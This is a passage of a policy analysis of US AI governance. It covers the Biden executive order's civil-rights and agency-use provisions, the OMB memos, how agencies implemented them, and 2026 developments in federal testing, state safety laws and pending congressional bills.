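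After Trump returned to office, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in office. NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. On 24 November, however, the centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on a new draft, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence".

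### Voluntary testing under Trump

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), keeps testing voluntary on paper. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. In practice, it is less clear whether testing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

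The arrangement is also far more secret than NIST's work under Biden, which went through public drafts. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Companies may find it hard to ignore this standard, which was MacCarthy's worry about standards in 2023, but outsiders cannot check whether it measures the right things.

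In September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies later agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

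### State laws and federal bills

States have gone further than Congress in making safety rules binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which gives work like NIST's some of the legal force that MacCarthy found missing. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,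 starting in 2028.

Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits. They called the companies' recent promises a step forward, but said these went only as far as the companies allowed.

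*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, the kind of body MacCarthy was glad Biden's order had avoided. They would also let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, make models meet government safety standards and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model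 almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

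## Would the order protect civil rights, and could agencies carry it out?

American law already forbids discrimination in housing, hiring and lending, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Section 7 of the order told agencies to apply that law to AI, so it could affect private businesses without waiting for Congress. Most of its specific tasks, though, were meetings, reports and guidance:

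- The Attorney General was to coordinate and support agencies' enforcement of existing civil rights law where AI was involved. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices.
- The Attorney General also had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting, and to recommend safeguards and limits.
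- The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use hiring software.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening and on online advertising for housing and credit.
- The health and agriculture departments had 180 days to address the automated systems that states and local governments use to run public benefits.

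Guidance of this kind tells companies how an enforcement agency reads the law. It doesn't change the law or give the agency more investigators.

### A refused tenant

In the Brookings round-up, Turner Lee asked how anyone would identify a civil rights violation in an opaque AI system, who would decide whether it deserved punishment, and what recourse the harmed person would have. These questions would arise, for example, if a landlord paid a company to score applicants from their credit, eviction and criminal records, then turned down a Black applicant because of the score.

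An applicant sees only their own refusal. Someone with the results for many applicants could see whether the tool rejects, for example, 40 of every 100 Black applicants and 20 of every 100 white applicants with similar rent histories, which would be good reason to investigate. The company may not record race, and Turner Lee pointed out in the Brookings podcast that a company can break the law without collecting such information. Section 7.3(c) required HUD to explain how using these records can lead to unlawful discrimination, but it did not require screening companies to test their tools, publish the results or allow inspections.

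HUD, the Justice Department and the courts share enforcement of the Fair Housing Act. The order called for agencies to work together but did not specify how large a disparity would justify a case, or which agency should bring it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps police background reports, is independent, so the order only encouraged it to issue its own guidance.

The order gave housing applicants no new recourse, since it created no right that anyone could enforce in court. They could still complain to HUD or sue, as they could before October 2023, but it was just as hard to get evidence from inside the AI tool. Turner Lee also doubted that people would know AI had made a decision about them, because nobody had to tell them.

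Turner Lee concluded that Congress would have to guide the agencies. This is true of new duties for companies, but an agency can already demand data once it has opened an investigation. A year later, in Brookings' anniversary collection, she wrote that the order still lacked the necessary enforcement and asked much the same questions.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Friedler and colleagues were more hopeful. Part of their case for "hard accountability" was that the order directed agencies to enforce civil rights protections rather than rely on voluntary standards. This was somewhat generous, since the order mostly told agencies to coordinate, and the duty in section 7.2(a) to prevent discrimination in federal programmes expressly excluded agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers. Their case was much stronger for the draft OMB memo, which came out two days after the order.

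*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the draft by the budget office's director, Shalanda Young (2023), listed uses of AI that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, such as screening job applicants, forecasting crime, deciding asylum claims and detecting benefit fraud. A second list covered uses presumed to be safety-impacting, such as running dams, power grids and vehicles. Friedler and colleagues liked this approach because agencies could apply the safeguards without first assessing every system's risks from scratch. An agency could take a system off the list only after a documented risk assessment.

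For a system in either class, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks and who would bear them, and the quality of its data. The agency then had to test the system in realistic conditions, and an office that had not helped build the system had to review the results.

Rights-impacting systems needed additional safeguards. The agency had to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and for data that could act as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. It also had to consult the people affected, notify anyone whose case the AI had meaningfully influenced, and give them a way to appeal to a human. If these safeguards were not in place by 1 August 2024, the agency had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver. Friedler and colleagues valued this combination of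 checks and contrasted it with the order's reliance on red-teaming for private companies' generative AI.

Young (2024) issued the final memo under the same title on 28 March 2024, the last day the order allowed. It moved the deadline for agencies to stop using non-compliant AI to 1 December and required human appeals only "where practicable". It also dropped the right to opt out of AI when an agency used it solely to prevent or investigate fraud, cyber incidents or crime. Under the draft, an agency "should not" use a tool whose disparities it could not fix, but the final memo required the agency to stop using the tool for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

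If a federal agency had used the tenant-screening tool, the memo would have addressed much of Turner Lee's concern. The agency would have had to look for the disparity itself, and its own officials would have decided whether to keep using the tool. The refused applicant would have received a notice and, where practicable, a human review. But the memo governed "only agencies' own use of AI", so a private landlord using the same tool did not have to do any of this.

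This explains much of MacCarthy's disagreement with Friedler and colleagues over how binding the order was. Turner Lee said in the podcast that federal agencies were not usually what people worried about most.

Unlike the order, the memo covered independent regulatory agencies, because it also drew on two statutes that define "agency" more broadly, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. But it exempted the intelligence agencies from the safeguards and did not cover AI in national security systems. Friedler and colleagues had warned that many uses could fall into this gap. They had also wanted the order to ban some practices outright, such as police use of software said to read emotions. The memo only presumed that use to be rights-impacting. In October 2024 the White House issued a separate framework for national security agencies. Kerry noted in the anniversary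 collection that this framework prohibited some uses, including tracking people because they had exercised protected rights.

### States, cities and federal grants

Friedler and colleagues wrote that the order attached no requirements or guidance for recipients of federal grants, such as cities and states. They were wrong about guidance, because Section 7.2(b) directed the Department of Agriculture to issue it to the state, local, tribal and territorial officials who run the department's benefit programmes. The guidance had to cover, among other things, when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer and how to audit the logic behind an individual decision. The health department had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states and localities use in its programmes, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals.

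They were right that the order set no binding conditions on grants. It also offered little guidance outside public benefits. For instance, the Attorney General only had to "consider" giving state and local prosecutors guidance on AI discrimination.

Young's final memo left this gap open. In it, she encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting criteria for grants, but did not require them to. For example, local authorities run public housing with federal money, so one could have used the screening tool without any of the memo's checks.

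### The public and its data

The order often mentioned consulting academics, companies and civil society groups, but Okolo, in the Brookings round-up, thought it was unclear how the government would engage the general public, especially those most at risk of harm. She also wanted more effort to make people aware of AI's role in job screening, social assistance and medical decisions.

The OMB memo partly addressed the first point by requiring agencies to consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI. The requirement was easy to meet, since acceptable methods ranged from public hearings to a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet with space for comments. The public could also comment on the draft memo for about a month, and OMB received 208 written submissions, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). However, this process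 was unlikely to reach people whose benefits had been cut by an algorithm, since few of them would read a draft memo.

Okolo also doubted that privacy technology could achieve much while people did not know how to restrict the use of their data. Kerry, the privacy specialist, saw more promise in the order's privacy section and highlighted two initiatives. One was a "long overdue" review of the personal information that agencies buy. The other was guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

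Both initiatives concerned the government's own conduct. For companies, the administration still needed Congress. Kerry read the White House fact sheet as a call for a comprehensive privacy law, which is broader than the children's privacy law MacCarthy described. A 2026 Brookings study of federal AI use cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that OMB's guidance on AI still did not fully address privacy.

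### What a .05 significance level would prove

Ray wanted AI tools to reach the .05 level of statistical significance, which many academic journals expect, before anyone used them in policing, courts, health care or hiring. Ray said this level means that "95% of the time there is confidence that the results are valid", which is a common misreading. The .05 level means that if a tool has no real effect, a test still has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to find one. Among tools that pass, the share that actually work also depends on how many of the tested tools work.

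Suppose researchers test 1,000 tools, of which 100 work, and their tests detect 80 per cent of the working ones. Then 80 working tools pass. Of the 900 useless tools, 5 per cent, or 45, pass by chance. In all, 125 tools pass, and 45 of them, or 36 per cent, are useless.

Statistical significance is also a poor test of fairness. Suppose a tool is wrong about 2 of 20 white people and 6 of 20 Black people. The error rate is three times as high for the Black group, but the difference is not significant at the .05 level because the groups are so small. An agency that waited for a significant result could clear a biased tool by testing it on too few people.

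Ray's other demand, that tools should work similarly whatever a person's background, is more useful. Ray cited a study in which facial recognition software misclassified Black women one time in three. The OMB memo was closer to this demand because it required agencies to compare performance across groups, but it set no numerical limit on the differences.

### Hiring, deadlines and Chief AI Officers

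Kerry predicted that the order would strain agencies' ability to master AI, and called its planned "talent surge" an early test. He wrote that the surge had a 40-day deadline, but the order allowed 45 days, and only for choosing priorities, setting up a task force and starting on recruitment plans. Friedler and colleagues gave the correct deadline and were more concerned about whom the government would hire. They argued that protecting rights takes lawyers, social scientists and experts in particular fields, as well as engineers.

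They were less accurate about other dates. They wrote that each agency had to name a Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for its use of AI, within 60 days of the order, and that agencies' AI strategies were due within a year of it. Section 10.1(b) counted the 60 days from the OMB memo, and the memo set the date for the strategies in the same way. The officers were therefore due on 27 May 2024, not at the end of 2023. For the strategies the difference was more serious, because they were due on 28 March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order. (Kerry's later statement that the order's deadlines ran up to 270 days was also mistaken, since several were a year or longer.)

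*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford study (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), found that by 20 October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies had published either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that they did not use AI. Under a similar requirement from Trump's first term, only 5 of 40 agencies had published plans.

Results were weaker for Chief AI Officers. Nearly all the large agencies had publicly named one, but only 80 of the 266 agencies overall had. Of the officers named, 89 per cent already held another senior post, most often as head of information technology. Friedler and colleagues had feared that agencies would treat the job as mainly technical, and these appointments partly support that concern. Funding was also short, as about two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets.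 Excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 for the officer's work.

According to the same study, the White House said that agencies had missed none of the order's deadlines. The GAO checked 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found all of them fully implemented. But a published plan shows only what an agency intends to do, and the Stanford researchers finished collecting their data before the December deadline for agencies to put the safeguards in place.

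### What agencies disclosed

Outsiders could check those safeguards mainly through the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish each year. Friedler and colleagues had warned in 2023 that agencies left out known uses and did not have to include the results of bias tests. In the Brookings anniversary collection, Friedler cited the example of the Justice Department, which had listed only four uses for 2023. It left out facial recognition, although the GAO had found that the department used it extensively.

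Reporting has improved a great deal since then. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 710 federal uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The Justice Department alone reported 170 law enforcement uses in 2025. Some of the increase comes from clearer instructions, and the inventories still leave out any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, has used.

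Most of these arrangements outlasted the order. Under Trump, OMB replaced its earlier memo but kept the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and changes to purchasing. The inventories also had a legal basis in the Advancing American AI Act, so revoking the order did not end them. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) describe the change as one from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance", in which managing risk supports faster use of AI and no longer sets the conditions for it. They also found that 89 per cent of the members of Trump's Chief AI Officers Council came from government jobs, against 19 per cent under Biden. That comparison is unreliable, because they classified Biden's members by their previous job and Trump's by their current one.

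The new memos merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single "high-impact" class. The Brookings study matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85 per cent of those in Biden's two classes were in the high-impact class. Agencies had downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. They downgraded more than half of these because the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

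A similar test already existed under Biden, though the study presents this one as a change under Trump. Young's memo defined both of its classes by whether the output was "a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency could have made much the same argument then. The test is also open to interpretation. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement cited it to take uses out of the high-impact class, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the label on tools that it said were not the sole basis for a decision.

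The hiring surge did less well. The government expected about 250 recruits by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. Recent recruits were especially vulnerable to the job cuts of early 2025 because staff on probation are easier to dismiss. Nobody has established how many of the AI specialists left.

In 2025, agencies omitted some of the required risk-management information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use. An agency may have tested a system without reporting the test, but someone turned down by the system cannot know whether it did.
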